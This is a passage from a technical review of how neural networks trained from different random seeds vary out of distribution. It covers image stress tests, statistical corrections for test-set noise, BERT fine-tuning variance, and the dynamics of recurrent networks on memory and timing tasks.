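| Pixelated | 19.7 | 2.4 |
| Low contrast | 9.1 | 0.8 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 | 0.7 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 | 0.3 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 | 0.2 |

The spread on pixelated images is about 24 times the in-distribution spread. The ratio is between three and eight on the other corruptions and about two on ObjectNet.

Most of the accuracy loss is also common to all fifty networks. Pixelation lowers the mean accuracy by 56 points, and a network two standard deviations above the mean would score less than five points higher than average. Recognising clear photographs does not obviously require failing on pixelated ones, so a structural conflict between the two tasks seems unlikely. More probably, this training procedure nearly always produces networks that handle pixelation badly, and the seed affects only how badly.

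### Cameras and hospitals

D'Amour and colleagues also fine-tuned networks to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. The networks differed only in their random initialisation at the fine-tuning stage. They performed similarly on photographs from camera types in the training data, but varied more on a camera type absent from that data. In a second experiment, networks that classified skin conditions with similar overall accuracy differed in their accuracy on particular skin types.

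Images can differ between hospitals as they do between cameras. Camelyon17 is a set of microscope images for detecting tumours, with training, validation and test images from different hospitals. Its creators trained the same network from scratch with ten seeds, and accuracy at the unseen hospitals varied widely. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) shows that changing the seed explored only a small part of the range of solutions the data allow, as D'Amour and colleagues had warned. The paper takes one of the ten networks and retrains only the final classifier, with everything else frozen. Ordinary retraining gives almost the same accuracy with every seed, but a method that searches for different classifiers finds more variation than there was among the ten complete networks.

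Medical stress tests are often small, however, so a network can score well on one by luck. To account for this, D'Amour and colleagues used permutation tests, which compare the observed spread with what random regroupings of the data would produce. The problem is serious for ordinary test sets too.

### Are some seeds better than others?

Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a small image classifier with 10,000 different seeds on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The worst network classified 89.01% of the 10,000 test images correctly and the best 90.83%, a difference of 1.82 points that computer vision researchers would regard as a publishable improvement. In a longer version of the experiment, the variation did not shrink after training had converged, and Picard concluded that some seeds are intrinsically better than others.

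The standard deviation was 0.23 points, and 10,000 draws from a bell curve should span about 7.7 standard deviations, or 1.8 points, so the range is less surprising than it looks. But the scores could follow a bell curve whether the best networks are really better or just happened to do well on those 10,000 images.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, tested this. He trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 with different seeds, split the test set into two halves of 5,000 images and compared each network's accuracy on the two. If some networks were really better, those that did well on the first half should also do well on the second. Among networks trained for 64 passes through the training data, the top quarter on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, and the best network on the first half was not above average on the second.

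The result was different for short training runs. After four passes, networks that did well on one half also tended to do well on the other, so some really had learned more than others.

### Separating noise from real differences

Jordan's explanation is that fully trained networks make nearly independent errors. A network that gets one image wrong is hardly more or less likely than the average network to get another wrong. For example, 36.2% of the networks classified one CIFAR-10 image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two events were independent, 22.0% of the networks would have classified both correctly, and 21.8% did.

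The same idea leads to a correction for noise. For a trained network, let eᵢ be 1 if it gets test example i wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The test error is the average of e₁, …, eₙ. Its variance across training runs has two parts:

Var(test error) = (1/n²) Σᵢ Var(eᵢ) + (1/n²) Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cov(eᵢ, eⱼ)

The first part comes from each example separately. If a share εᵢ of the networks gets example i wrong, then Var(eᵢ) = εᵢ(1 − εᵢ), as for a biased coin. The second part is positive when networks that get one example wrong also tend to get others wrong.

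Now imagine an unlimited test set from the same distribution. The first part shrinks in proportion to 1/n, because the lucky and unlucky examples average out. What remains is the average covariance between two randomly chosen examples, and this is the variance in the networks' true error rates. To estimate it from a finite test set, one subtracts the first part from the observed variance. The second part contains n(n − 1) pairs but divides by n², so a small rescaling completes the correction:

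σ̂² = n/(n − 1) × [ Var(test error) − (1/n²) Σᵢ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) ]

The calculation needs only a record of which examples each network got wrong. The estimate can be slightly negative when the true variance is close to zero. It would also be negative for networks A, B and C in the earlier ten-question example, because their scores were closer together than independent errors would make them.

On CIFAR-10, the observed standard deviation after 64 passes was 0.149 points. Independent errors alone would give 0.145, and correcting for them leaves 0.033. After four passes, the observed standard deviation was 0.56 points and the corrected one was 0.52, so almost all of that spread was real.

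Correcting for noise can also reveal changes that are barely visible in the raw figures. Doubling the size of the training steps raised the observed standard deviation only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but Jordan estimates that the variance in true accuracy grew fivefold.

### One thousand fine-tunings of each BERT

Jordan then applied the correction to two sizes of BERT, base and large. He fine-tuned each 1,000 times on MRPC, the task of deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases. The test set has only 1,725 examples, so noise should be considerable. The middle row of the table is calculated from the other two by subtracting their variances.

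| Standard deviation of test error (points) | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 0.80 | 2.24 |
| Due to noise | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| After correction | 0.21 | 2.08 |

The noise is about the same for both models, but it makes up 93% of the observed variance for BERT-base and only 14% for BERT-large. Correcting for this noise increases the ratio of BERT-large's variance to BERT-base's from about eight to about a hundred.

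Training several BERT-base networks and keeping the best one barely helped. The 15% of networks with the best validation scores were only 0.09 points better than average on the test set. For BERT-large, a good validation score did indicate a better network. Its test accuracy varied by more than 15 points between runs, and Jordan describes its fine-tuning as pathologically unstable.

The experiment shows that the same correction can remove nearly all of a spread or hardly any of it. MRPC's test examples are in-distribution, however, so the experiment does not show how the correction affects the spread on OOD data.

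### What remains under distribution shift

Jordan trained 1,000 copies of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on ImageNet and tested them on five sets of images, four of them new. One of the new sets, ImageNet-V2, was meant to match the original distribution, while the other three differ from it on purpose.

| Test set | Standard deviation after correction (points) |
|---|---|
| ImageNet validation images | 0.034 |
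| ImageNet-V2 | 0.071 |
| ObjectNet | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons and other renditions) | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 0.257 |

On the original ImageNet images, the observed standard deviation was 0.118 points, and noise accounted for about 92% of the variance. The real spread, excluding noise, was five to eight times larger on the three shifted sets. The differences are still modest, with an expected gap of a little over one point on drawings between the best and worst of fifty networks.

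The same reasoning provides a quick check on older results, even without a record of individual answers. If the average accuracy on n test examples is p, noise from independent errors cannot produce a standard deviation above √(p(1 − p)/n). This limit is loose because it treats all examples as equally difficult, and on CIFAR-10 it overstates the noise variance by a factor of about 2.5.

For D'Amour and colleagues' 50,000 pixelated test images, the limit on noise is 0.18 points and the observed spread is 2.4, so noise explains less than 1% of the variance. The spreads on blurred and low-contrast images are also far above the limit of 0.13 points. For altered brightness, the limit is 0.22 points and the observed spread is 0.3, so noise could account for around half of the variance. ObjectNet has about 18,600 images in classes that ImageNet also contains, which gives a limit of 0.32 points,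 above the observed 0.2. D'Amour and colleagues' ObjectNet figure therefore does not establish a real difference between networks, although Jordan found one in a larger experiment.

Noise does not explain the spread in the BERT results on HANS. With 1,000 sentence pairs of each type, it could produce a standard deviation of at most 1.2 points on subject-object swaps, but the observed standard deviation was 17 points.

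Jordan's challenge thus explains most of the spread in ID accuracy but very little of the large OOD spreads. OOD spreads of a few tenths of a point need to be checked individually.

His argument also applies only to average scores. Pairs of his CIFAR-10 networks disagreed on about 5% of the test images, and a larger test set would bring their scores closer together without reducing that disagreement.

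### Why OOD errors go together

Zhou, Nie and colleagues had split the variance of test accuracy into the same two parts three years before Jordan, in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets* (2020). They fine-tuned BERT ten times for natural language inference and tested it on many sets of sentence pairs. The table gives the square root of each part, in percentage points.

| Test set | Observed | From single examples | From shared errors |
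|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, same genres as training | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| MNLI, new genres | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| HANS | 1.51 | 0.10 | 1.51 |
| Numerical reasoning stress test | 3.76 | 0.33 | 3.74 |
| Quantities, real-world text | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| Quantities, artificial text | 3.47 | 0.31 | 3.45 |

The part of the variance that comes from single examples is no larger on HANS than on MNLI. Nearly all the extra variance on HANS comes from each network getting many examples right or wrong together.

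Zhou and colleagues attribute this to how people build such tests. HANS fills a small number of sentence templates with different nouns and verbs, so a thousand sentences from one template test almost the same thing. They compared the networks' answers to pairs of HANS examples and found that the strongly correlated examples formed blocks that matched the templates. The two tests of reasoning about quantities are consistent with this explanation. The artificial version had five times the spread of the version based on real text, although the two also differed in difficulty.

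Jordan's unlimited test set contains only examples from the same distribution. For a HANS template, these would be sentences with the same structure. A large corrected spread therefore reflects a real difference in how the networks handle that structure, but it is weak evidence that they differ in their command of grammar generally. Pixelation is similar because it changes every photograph in the same way, so a network that handles it slightly better gains on thousands of images at once.

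Some changes of distribution do not have this effect. MNLI's second test set comes from genres absent from the training data, but the spread on it is no larger than on the first. The examples in a mixture of new genres probably do not all share the same unfamiliar feature.

A theory by Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2024) may explain why networks differ. They analysed logistic regression, a simple classifier with one weight for each input feature. If a feature is always zero in the training data, its weight is never updated and keeps its random starting value. That value has no effect on ID inputs but changes the answer when the feature appears in new data. The theory therefore predicts more variation between runs when new inputs lie outside the range of the training data. Jordan thinks his results support this, because drawings produced 13 times as much real variance as ImageNet-V2. However,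 deep networks are much more complicated than logistic regression, and five test sets are too few to settle whether the theory applies to them.

### From one stress test to another

D'Amour and colleagues found only weak correlations between networks' results on different stress tests. The correlations should be stronger if some networks were generally more robust. Jordan tested 1,000 ImageNet networks on five test sets. Of the ten possible pairs of sets, only ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, which both contain many sketch-like pictures, had more than a trace of correlation. Their R² was 0.14, which means that accuracy on one accounts for 14% of the variance in accuracy on the other. For ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet, R² was 0.001.

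Noise weakens such correlations, so some of the low values may understate the true ones. Only about 8% of the variance in accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images reflects real differences between networks. Even if true ImageNet accuracy completely determined accuracy on drawings, the observed R² between the two could not exceed 0.08. An observed value just below 0.01 could therefore correspond to a true value above 0.1. Noise is a much weaker explanation for a low correlation between drawings and ObjectNet, since the networks really do differ on both.

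For Camelyon17, *Predicting is not Understanding* likewise reports various trade-offs between accuracy at one group of unseen hospitals and accuracy at another, with neither correlated with ID accuracy. There seems to be no single ranking of networks from robust to fragile. A seed that does well by chance on one kind of OOD input is usually about average on another, unless the two kinds have something obvious in common.

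This makes it hard to select a reliable network in advance. Zhou and colleagues tried an unrealistically favourable method, using 80% of each stress test to choose the best saved version of each training run and the other 20% to measure its accuracy. This raised mean accuracy but did not make the runs more consistent. On the numerical test, the mean rose from 41.1% to 48.2%, but the standard deviation across seeds was still 2.6 points. On a test of misleading word overlap, the mean rose from 59.9% to 66.0%, while the standard deviation tripled from 0.9 to 2.7 points.

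### Later checks for noise

*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* applies Jordan's split-half test to certified robustness. The ten networks whose robustness varied so widely classify handwritten digits, and their ordinary accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points. The paper also covers ten networks trained to detect frost in images of Mars. It tries to certify each network's answers on 100 images, then splits the images into halves. The correlation between halves was above 0.96 for the digit classifiers, so some seeds did produce more robust networks, but it fell as low as 0.31 for the Mars classifiers.

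The paper concludes that adding test data is unlikely to solve the problem. That is right for the digits but doubtful for Mars. With 100 images, noise alone can produce a standard deviation of up to about five points, and the Mars networks had standard deviations between 4.9 and 6.3 points at five of the six perturbation sizes tested. Noise could explain half or more of the variance in those cases, and testing on more images would reduce that noise.

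Ginjala and colleagues tested whether the spread across seeds was noise by enlarging the test set. They measured how unequally their speech recognisers handled different accents by dividing the error rate of the worst-served group by that of the best-served. Increasing the number of recordings from 2,333 to 8,998 made the confidence interval for a single network nine times narrower, but the standard deviation across seeds fell only from 1.27 to 1.22. It should have fallen sharply if the spread had been noise. However, the error-rate ratio closely follows overall accuracy, so the networks may have differed more in their general accuracy on Common Voice recordings than in how equally they handled accents.

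The spread in that study also depended on the training data. The seed had more effect than a deliberate design change on 23 of 30 fairness measures with 460 hours of clean recordings, but on only 6 with 960 hours of more varied recordings. Training for three passes instead of one did not reduce the variation.

Noise and real differences are particularly easy to confuse in medicine, where test sets are small. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, collected standard deviations across seeds from earlier work on tumours, prostates and lymph nodes, which ranged from 0.002 to 0.024 on performance scales with a maximum of 1. They then simulated comparisons between two methods, assuming a standard deviation of 0.01 for each. An apparent advantage of one percentage point was very likely to be false however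 large the test set was, and only differences above about three points were reliable.

Jordan's correction suggests this may be too pessimistic. The standard deviations came from test sets of 16 to 188 cases, so they already contain noise from the choice of cases. The simulation adds a separate allowance for that noise, which counts part of it twice, and keeps the standard deviations constant as the test set grows. Sanchez and colleagues expect the overall variation to be smaller on larger test sets, but they think it may remain substantial within subgroups of patients.

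## Recurrent networks whose hidden differences appear when tasks are extended

Experimenters can test a recurrent network out of distribution by running the same task for longer than in training, rather than by changing the input, as blurring a photograph or switching to another hospital does. The networks in these experiments are small, usually with twenty to about a hundred units, so researchers can often trace a wrong answer to the internal process that produced it.

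### Fixed points and limit cycles

A recurrent network has a *state*, which is a list of numbers with one entry for each unit. At every time step t it combines its previous state h with the current input x to compute a new state,

h_t = F(h_{t−1}, x_t)

and it reads its output from that state. Because each state feeds into the next, the network can hold information after the input has gone.

When no input arrives, the state moves under its own dynamics. A *fixed point* is a state that does not change from one step to the next. It is stable if nearby states move towards it, like a ball settling at the bottom of a bowl, and unstable if they move away, like a ball on a hilltop. Two stable fixed points are enough to store the answer to a yes-or-no question, since an input can push the state to one or the other, where it stays. At a *slow point*, the state moves, but too slowly to matter during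 the task.

A *limit cycle* is a closed loop that the state goes round repeatedly. If the loop is stable, the state returns to it after a small disturbance, much as a pendulum clock recovers its usual swing after a light knock. Over a short time, a state moving slowly round a loop can be hard to distinguish from one near a slow point.

### Three ways to reach the same place at the same time

Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, began with a network of only two neurons. Its state x starts at (1, 0), receives no input, and changes continuously according to

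dx/dt = −x + W tanh(x)

The first term pulls both neurons towards zero. The second, with four trainable weights W, lets each neuron drive itself and the other. The task is to bring the state to (0, 1) at time T = 10. The loss is half the squared distance between the state and that target at time T, so where the state goes before or after doesn't affect it.

Turner and colleagues trained 10,000 such networks from random starting weights and found solutions with different dynamics. In one, the state settles at a stable fixed point near the target. In another, the state keeps circling on a limit cycle that passes near the target. In a third, the activity grows, passes through the target at the right time and then decays to zero. All three are equally good at T = 10, and their differences become obvious only after that.

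A simpler version, which Turner and colleagues also analysed, makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Here each step just multiplies the state by W, and the network has to get from (1, 0) to (0, 1) in two steps. These three choices of W all have zero loss:

| W | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 45° | (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) | (−1, 0) | Circles every 8 steps |
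| Rows (0, 0) and (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | Stays at the target |
| Rows (0, 0) and (2, 0.5) | (0, 2) | (0, 1) | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0.25) | Fades to zero |

A rotation by 225° also works, because two such turns make one full circle and a quarter. But W can't change gradually from the 45° rotation to the 225° one without failing the task on the way. Let the state after the first step be (a, b). The two rotations give b opposite signs, so a gradual change between them must pass through b = 0. There, the first step only rescales the starting state, and the second step does the same again, giving (a², 0) instead of the target. Solutions with positive b and solutions with negative b are therefore two separate families.

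Solutions for the original two-neuron network are arranged similarly. Some lie on one continuous surface of low loss, along which the dynamics change from one kind to another, and others lie in regions disconnected from it. Which kind of solution training reaches depends largely on the starting weights, but also on the neurons' activation function. When Turner and colleagues replaced tanh with ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, no network learned a limit cycle, and in some networks the state grew without limit after T.

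### Three tasks with memory and timing

Turner and colleagues then turned to three tasks that neuroscientists use with animals:

- *Delayed discrimination*: two pulses arrive, separated by a delay of up to 24 steps, and the network reports which was stronger.
- *Interval discrimination*: two pulses mark out two successive intervals of 10 to 30 steps each, and the network reports which interval was longer.
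- *Interval reproduction*: a "Ready" pulse and a "Set" pulse arrive 20 to 50 steps apart, and the network has to produce a "Go" pulse after waiting the same time again.

They trained 400 networks of 20, 30, 40 or 50 units on each task, and stopped training once the mean squared error fell to 10⁻⁴. To test extrapolation, they raised each task parameter beyond its training range, using stronger pulses, longer delays or longer intervals, and recorded the outputs.

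Two networks trained to reproduce time intervals show what extending a task can reveal. In one, the network's state followed separate paths while timing the first and second intervals. In the other, it followed the same path for both, and that path led directly to the Go pulse. The Set pulse normally arrived in time to interrupt the state's progress along the path. When Set came much later than it ever did in training, the second network reached the end of the path and produced Go before Set arrived.

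### From a limit cycle to an oscillating answer

One delayed-discrimination network illustrates how internal dynamics lead to OOD errors. The strength of the first pulse determines which limit cycle the network's state enters, and the state moves around that cycle until the second pulse arrives. Because the delay varied during training, the state could be anywhere on the cycle when the second pulse arrived, and the network learned to answer correctly from every position.

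When pulses are stronger and delays longer than in training, the network's answer depends on where its state is on the loop. The same two pulses lead to one answer at some delays and the opposite answer at others, alternating as the delay grows. If one lap takes P steps, a state that has settled onto the loop is in the same place after delays of d and d + P, so the answers repeat every P steps. The correct answer does not depend on the delay, so a network whose answer alternates must be wrong at some delays.

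Another network with a similarly low training error has no such cycle. Its state settles near a different slow point for each strength of the first pulse, so a longer delay hardly changes its state when the second pulse arrives. This network could still fail at very long delays, because a state near a slow point drifts, but nothing in these dynamics would make its answers alternate.

The choice of test delay therefore affects the measured spread. At a single long delay, a cycling network may happen to be right, and two cycling networks with different periods may happen to agree. Testing a range of delays avoids this.

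### Reducing each network to a graph

Comparing hundreds of networks this way by eye would be slow and subjective. Earlier work had classified networks by their fixed points, but timing tasks depend mostly on what the state does while it is moving. Turner and colleagues instead wrote a program that summarises each network as a graph of nodes and arrows, which they call its *reduced dynamics*:

1. Run the network without input from a chosen starting state and record the states it passes through as a chain of nodes.
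2. Apply a task input, such as the Ready pulse, wherever the task allows it. Follow the state until it enters a cycle or almost stops, and add this path as a new branch.
3. Merge the branch with an earlier one from the point where the two converge.
4. Simplify the graph with a set of rules, each of which looks at up to four nodes and removes those that add nothing about the outputs or the effects of inputs.

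For step 3, the program needs to decide when two states are close enough to count as the same. If q(h) is the distance the state moves in the next step, the score for two states h and h′ is

2‖h − h′‖ / (q(h) + q(h′))

This score is the distance between the two states divided by their average step length. For example, two states that are 0.1 apart and each move 0.2 per step have a score of 0.5, or half a step. Low scores along a stretch of both paths indicate that the paths have converged.

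In the finished graph, each node stands for a region of states with the same output and the same possible pasts and futures. A limit cycle appears as a node with an arrow back to itself. The simplification discards durations, so the graph of an interval-reproduction network can show that Go may come before Set, but not that the two intervals match.

### How many types there were

| Task | Most common types | Share of the 400 networks |
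|---|---|---|
| Interval reproduction | 4 | 93% |
| Interval discrimination | 4 | 88% |
| Delayed discrimination | 8 | 69% |

Most networks fall into a few types, although about 124 of the delayed-discrimination networks had rarer graphs. Some of that variety may come from the method, because this task has more kinds of input and the program could not compress this task's graphs as much. The number of types also depends on the threshold for merging paths, since a stricter threshold keeps more detail. Each group of 400 mixes four network sizes, so the proportions do not reflect the random seed alone.

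The design of the network shifted the proportions further. Turner and colleagues repeated the interval reproduction task with GRU and LSTM networks, which have gates that control how much of the old state to keep. Some types appeared in all three designs, but the most common type among the GRU networks did not appear in any of the 400 simple networks.

The graphs come from very long simulations, which no one can run on an animal's brain. Turner and colleagues therefore asked whether activity on trained inputs was enough to predict a network's type. They measured features such as how sharply the state's path curved, how fast the state was moving at the end of an interval, and how similar its paths were in different parts of the task. They trained a classifier on these features in 90% of the networks and tested it on the rest, repeating this for 50 different splits.

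The predictions were better than chance for all three tasks, but far from perfect. For interval reproduction, the classifier often confused the two most common types, whose dynamics are similar on trained intervals and differ only after the Go pulse. For interval discrimination, it could distinguish the types with limit cycles from those without. A curved path during training indicates that a cycle will form, but the dynamics during training may not reveal how a network will respond to an input that never occurred in training.

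### Why an earlier study found one solution

Two years earlier, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*. They trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks, using 30 seeds for each of 96 combinations of design and settings. The designs included simple, GRU and LSTM networks and one other gated type.

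In the *flip-flop* task used by Maheswaranathan and colleagues, three input channels send occasional pulses of +1 or −1, and three outputs must each hold the value of the last pulse on their own channel. The typical network stored the 2³ = 8 possible combinations as stable fixed points arranged like the corners of a cube. Unstable fixed points between the corners directed the state from one corner to another when a pulse arrived. To compare networks, they started the state near each fixed point 100 times and recorded where it ended up. The resulting graphs were very similar across all the designs.

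The other two tasks gave similar results. Networks that had to produce a sine wave of a requested frequency oscillated around a single fixed point for each frequency. In *context-dependent integration*, the network receives two noisy streams of numbers and has to keep a running total of whichever one a cue selects. Networks of every design stored the total as a position along a line of approximate fixed points, though the gated ones used more dimensions for the computation.

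The shapes traced by the activity varied much more than the fixed points did, and they varied systematically with the network's design. By a standard measure of correlation between activity patterns, two trained networks with different activation functions could even be less similar than a trained network and an untrained one. Differences in activity are therefore weak evidence that two networks solve a task differently.

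The comparison of fixed points could also have missed differences between networks. It required networks with equal numbers of fixed points, so for the flip-flop task Maheswaranathan and colleagues excluded those whose number differed from the most common one. The excluded networks were less than 10% of the total, but they were the most likely to have found a different solution.

Turner and colleagues offer two reasons for the disagreement. They chose different tasks, and they tested their networks on unexpected inputs. Their results suggest that the tasks matter more. When they trained networks on context-dependent integration and gave them unusual inputs, the errors varied considerably, even among networks with very low training error. But the networks differed only in degree, and all of them still relied on an approximate line of fixed points.

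They conjecture that the important feature of a task is how often it requires an informative output. The three tasks of Maheswaranathan and colleagues require one at every step, which constrains the network's state throughout the trial. The timing and memory tasks require one only at the end, so the state can evolve in many ways and still reach that output.

Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, provide some evidence that extending a task can reveal hidden differences between networks. They trained more than 35,000 recurrent networks, most of them to wait after a cue and then give the matching response. Some networks used slow points and others used limit cycles. Both kinds responded correctly during the trial, but in small networks that they examined in detail, a limit cycle repeated the response after the trial ended, while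 slow points led to a steady state. When the task also required zero output for a short period after the response, only limit cycles remained.

Longer delays and larger training steps also favoured limit cycles. In the simplified models that Kurtkaya and colleagues analysed, doubling the delay reduces the largest usable training step by a factor of 16 to 32 for slow points, but only 4 to 8 for limit cycles. Slow points therefore become unlearnable before limit cycles do as delays get longer. One network switched from slow points to a limit cycle during training.

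Networks can also differ when the output matters throughout, if the requirement on it is loose. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) found several internal structures for one task and one loss function, and points out that a broad target band lets different networks oscillate at different frequencies within it. The comparison of 3,400 recurrent networks directly addresses how task complexity affects the spread.

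### Why new seeds can miss solutions

As with the stress tests, agreement between seeds does not rule out other solutions. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, analyse a task with solutions that ordinary training tends to miss. A linear network receives a number z as a brief pulse and must output z after a delay τ. As in the two-neuron task, its output at other times does not matter.

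One solution stores z along a single direction in state space. Activity along this direction decays as e^(−(1−α)t), where α is the strength of the feedback, so it hardly fades when α is just below 1. Another solution passes the signal along a chain of N units, amplifying it on the way so that it peaks at the output around time τ. The chain's total squared activity over time can be as low as about πτ/N, which shrinks as the chain gets longer, but the chain needs much larger weights.

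Gradient descent from small starting weights finds a solution like the first network, because it tends towards small weights. Training from a hundred different seeds would presumably lead to that solution every time, even though the chain also produces z at time τ. The two networks would differ after τ, when the first would keep producing nearly the same output and the chain's output would decay.

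Qian and Pehlevan (2025) changed the training objective to find other solutions in ordinary nonlinear networks, in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*. Their method, *Iterative Neural Similarity Deflation*, trains a reference network as usual, then trains a second network to do the task while penalising it if its activity predicts the first network's. It penalises a third network for resembling either of the first two, and so on.

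The penalty uses linear prediction. Let X be the activity of the new network and Y that of the reference network on the same inputs. The similarity is

r² = 1 − min over M of ‖XM − Y‖² / ‖Y‖²

where M is any linear map from one network's units to the other's. The method first removes the part of the activity that determines the output, since two networks that do the same task have to share that part. The direction of prediction matters too. If the penalty measured how well the old network predicted the new one, the new network could keep the old solution in a few units and fill the others with irrelevant activity. Predicting the old network from the new one closes this loophole, because the copied solution would still predict the original perfectly.

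Qian and Pehlevan tried this on the flip-flop task, context-dependent integration and MemoryPro, in which the network has to remember an angle. For comparison, they trained 40 ordinary networks on each task, with ten seeds at each of four scales of starting weights. The ordinary networks all converged on the familiar arrangements of fixed points, while the penalised networks tended to store information in oscillating activity.

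The alternatives usually did slightly worse under training conditions, but some did better outside them:

- On context-dependent integration, the second alternative was moderately better than the ordinary networks when the inputs were very noisy, and it remained accurate on longer trials.
- On the flip-flop task, the second alternative had a moderate advantage at high noise.
- On MemoryPro, the first alternative was clearly better when both the noise and the share of the trial spent remembering were high, but clearly worse when that share was low. The second alternative never beat the ordinary networks.

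These results show that a network of the same size can outperform all 40 ordinary networks on some OOD inputs. However, they include only one example of each alternative, which is too few to tell how often a penalised network would do better.

### Walking away from a trained network

A more recent method starts from a network that has already learned the task and changes its weights while keeping its outputs nearly the same. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian null space continuation*, begin by measuring how far a network with weights θ departs from the original, with weights θ₀:

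L(θ) = ½ × average over inputs x of ‖f_θ(x) − f_θ₀(x)‖²

At θ₀ this loss is at its minimum of zero, so its slope is also zero. For a small change δ in the weights, the loss is therefore about ½ δᵀHδ, where H is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves. In directions where this curvature is close to zero, changing the weights hardly changes the outputs. These directions make up the approximate *null space*.

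The method takes a small step within the null space and then a few ordinary training steps to undo any drift in the outputs. It recalculates the flat directions as it goes, because they change. The steps within the null space can be random or chosen to maximise the difference in internal activity or dynamics.

Huang, Ostrow and colleagues applied this to networks with 64 units and 4,611 weights and biases that had learned the flip-flop task. About 96% of the directions were flat by the threshold they used for random walks. On one random walk, the eight fixed points disappeared. The state instead kept moving within eight separate regions, one for each memory, but the outputs held steady.

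They also compared the walks with ten networks trained from new seeds. All of the networks had an accuracy above 99.9% on the task. The networks from new seeds had activity patterns close to the original's, while the steered walks reached patterns far outside that group, even though they changed the weights less than a new seed did. Networks trained from different seeds can therefore have widely scattered weights but still represent only one kind of solution.

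The new solutions were often worse on OOD inputs. With weaker pulses than in training, two of the three walk endpoints lost accuracy before the original network. With rarer pulses, which left longer stretches to remember, the endpoint steered towards different dynamics failed first. But in another experiment, in which recurrent networks guided simulated flies to the source of a smell, an alternative network did better than the original when the smell was sparse or the wind changed direction. Neither search method selects for OOD performance, so there is no reason to expect an unusual solution to generalise better on average.

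Ordinary training does not undo the changes either. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues resumed training on the flip-flop task for 8,000 steps from the endpoints of their steered walks. The weights moved only a little, and the networks kept their unusual activity and dynamics. Networks can evidently stay at these solutions under gradient descent, even though training from ten new seeds had not reached one.

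## 3,400 recurrent networks compared by behaviour, dynamics and weights

Some memory networks rely on slow points and others on limit cycles, even when they are trained on the same task with the same procedure. Huang and colleagues asked what makes such differences larger or smaller. Across four tasks, they varied task difficulty, how much the networks' internal features changed during training, the number of units, and the penalties on the weights. In each of the 68 resulting conditions, they trained 50 networks from different random starting weights, 3,400 in total.

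Huang and colleagues, who presented the work at NeurIPS in 2025, measured how much the networks in each condition differed in their scores on longer trials, in how their activity changed over time, and in their weights. These differences did not always rise and fall together. They reported that harder tasks and stronger feature learning had consistent effects on dynamics and weights but "mixed effects on behavior".

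### Four tasks and a common stopping rule

The standard network had 128 units and updated its state h at each step according to

h_t = tanh(W_h h_{t−1} + W_x x_t + b)

W_h holds the recurrent weights, which connect the units to one another. W_x holds the input weights, and b is a list of constants. Another set of weights maps the state to the output.

| Task | What the network must do | Training loss required | OOD test |
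|---|---|---|---|
| Flip-flop | Hold the last pulse on each input channel | 0.001 | 200 steps instead of 100 |
| Delayed discrimination | Report which of two pulses was stronger | 0.01 | Delay twice as long |
| Sine wave generation | Produce a wave of the requested frequency | 0.05 | 200 steps instead of 100 |
| Path integration | Track a position from speed and direction | 0.05 | 200 steps instead of 100 |

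Huang and colleagues estimated that predicting the next correct output takes 25 steps of input history on delayed discrimination, but only one or two on the other tasks.

Each run stopped shortly after its mean squared error reached the value in the table. Within each condition, the standard deviation of the final training losses was 1% to 18% of their mean. These small differences did not follow the trends in the other measurements, so uneven training is unlikely to explain the results.

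Each network's OOD score is its mean squared error on the longer trials. Behavioural degeneracy is the standard deviation of these scores across the networks in a condition.

### Comparing how activity changes over time

To compare internal dynamics, Huang and colleagues used *Dynamical Similarity Analysis* (DSA), a method that Ostrow and colleagues introduced in 2023. It fits a simple rule to each network's activity and then measures how different the rules are:

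1. Run both networks on the training trials and record their states at every step.
2. Keep only the directions of activity that together account for 99% of the variance.
3. Join each state to a number of earlier ones, so that each entry describes a short stretch of history.
4. Find the matrix A that best predicts each entry from the one before. The joined states make it possible for a linear rule to approximate nonlinear dynamics.
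5. Rotate or reflect one network's matrix to match the other's as closely as possible, and measure the remaining difference.

The distance is

d(A₁, A₂) = min over Q of ‖A₁ − QA₂Q⁻¹‖

where Q is a rotation or reflection and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

If two systems each have two state variables, and one system's state turns clockwise by 10° at every step while the other's turns anticlockwise by 10°, the distance between the systems is zero, because a reflection converts one into the other. If the second system's state instead shrinks towards zero by 2% a step without turning, the distance is about 0.25, and no rotation or reflection can reduce it.

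*Dynamical degeneracy* is the average distance between all pairs of networks in a condition, or 1,225 pairs for 50 networks. Two samples of activity from the same network give slightly different matrices, so Huang and colleagues measured a noise floor by randomly splitting each network's recorded activity in two and calculating the distance between the halves. The 95% intervals for this distance ranged from 0.006–0.009 on the hardest flip-flop task to 0.057–0.102 on the easiest sine wave task. On average, these distances were about a tenth of those between networks, so sampling error cannot explain most of the differences.

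### Comparing weights

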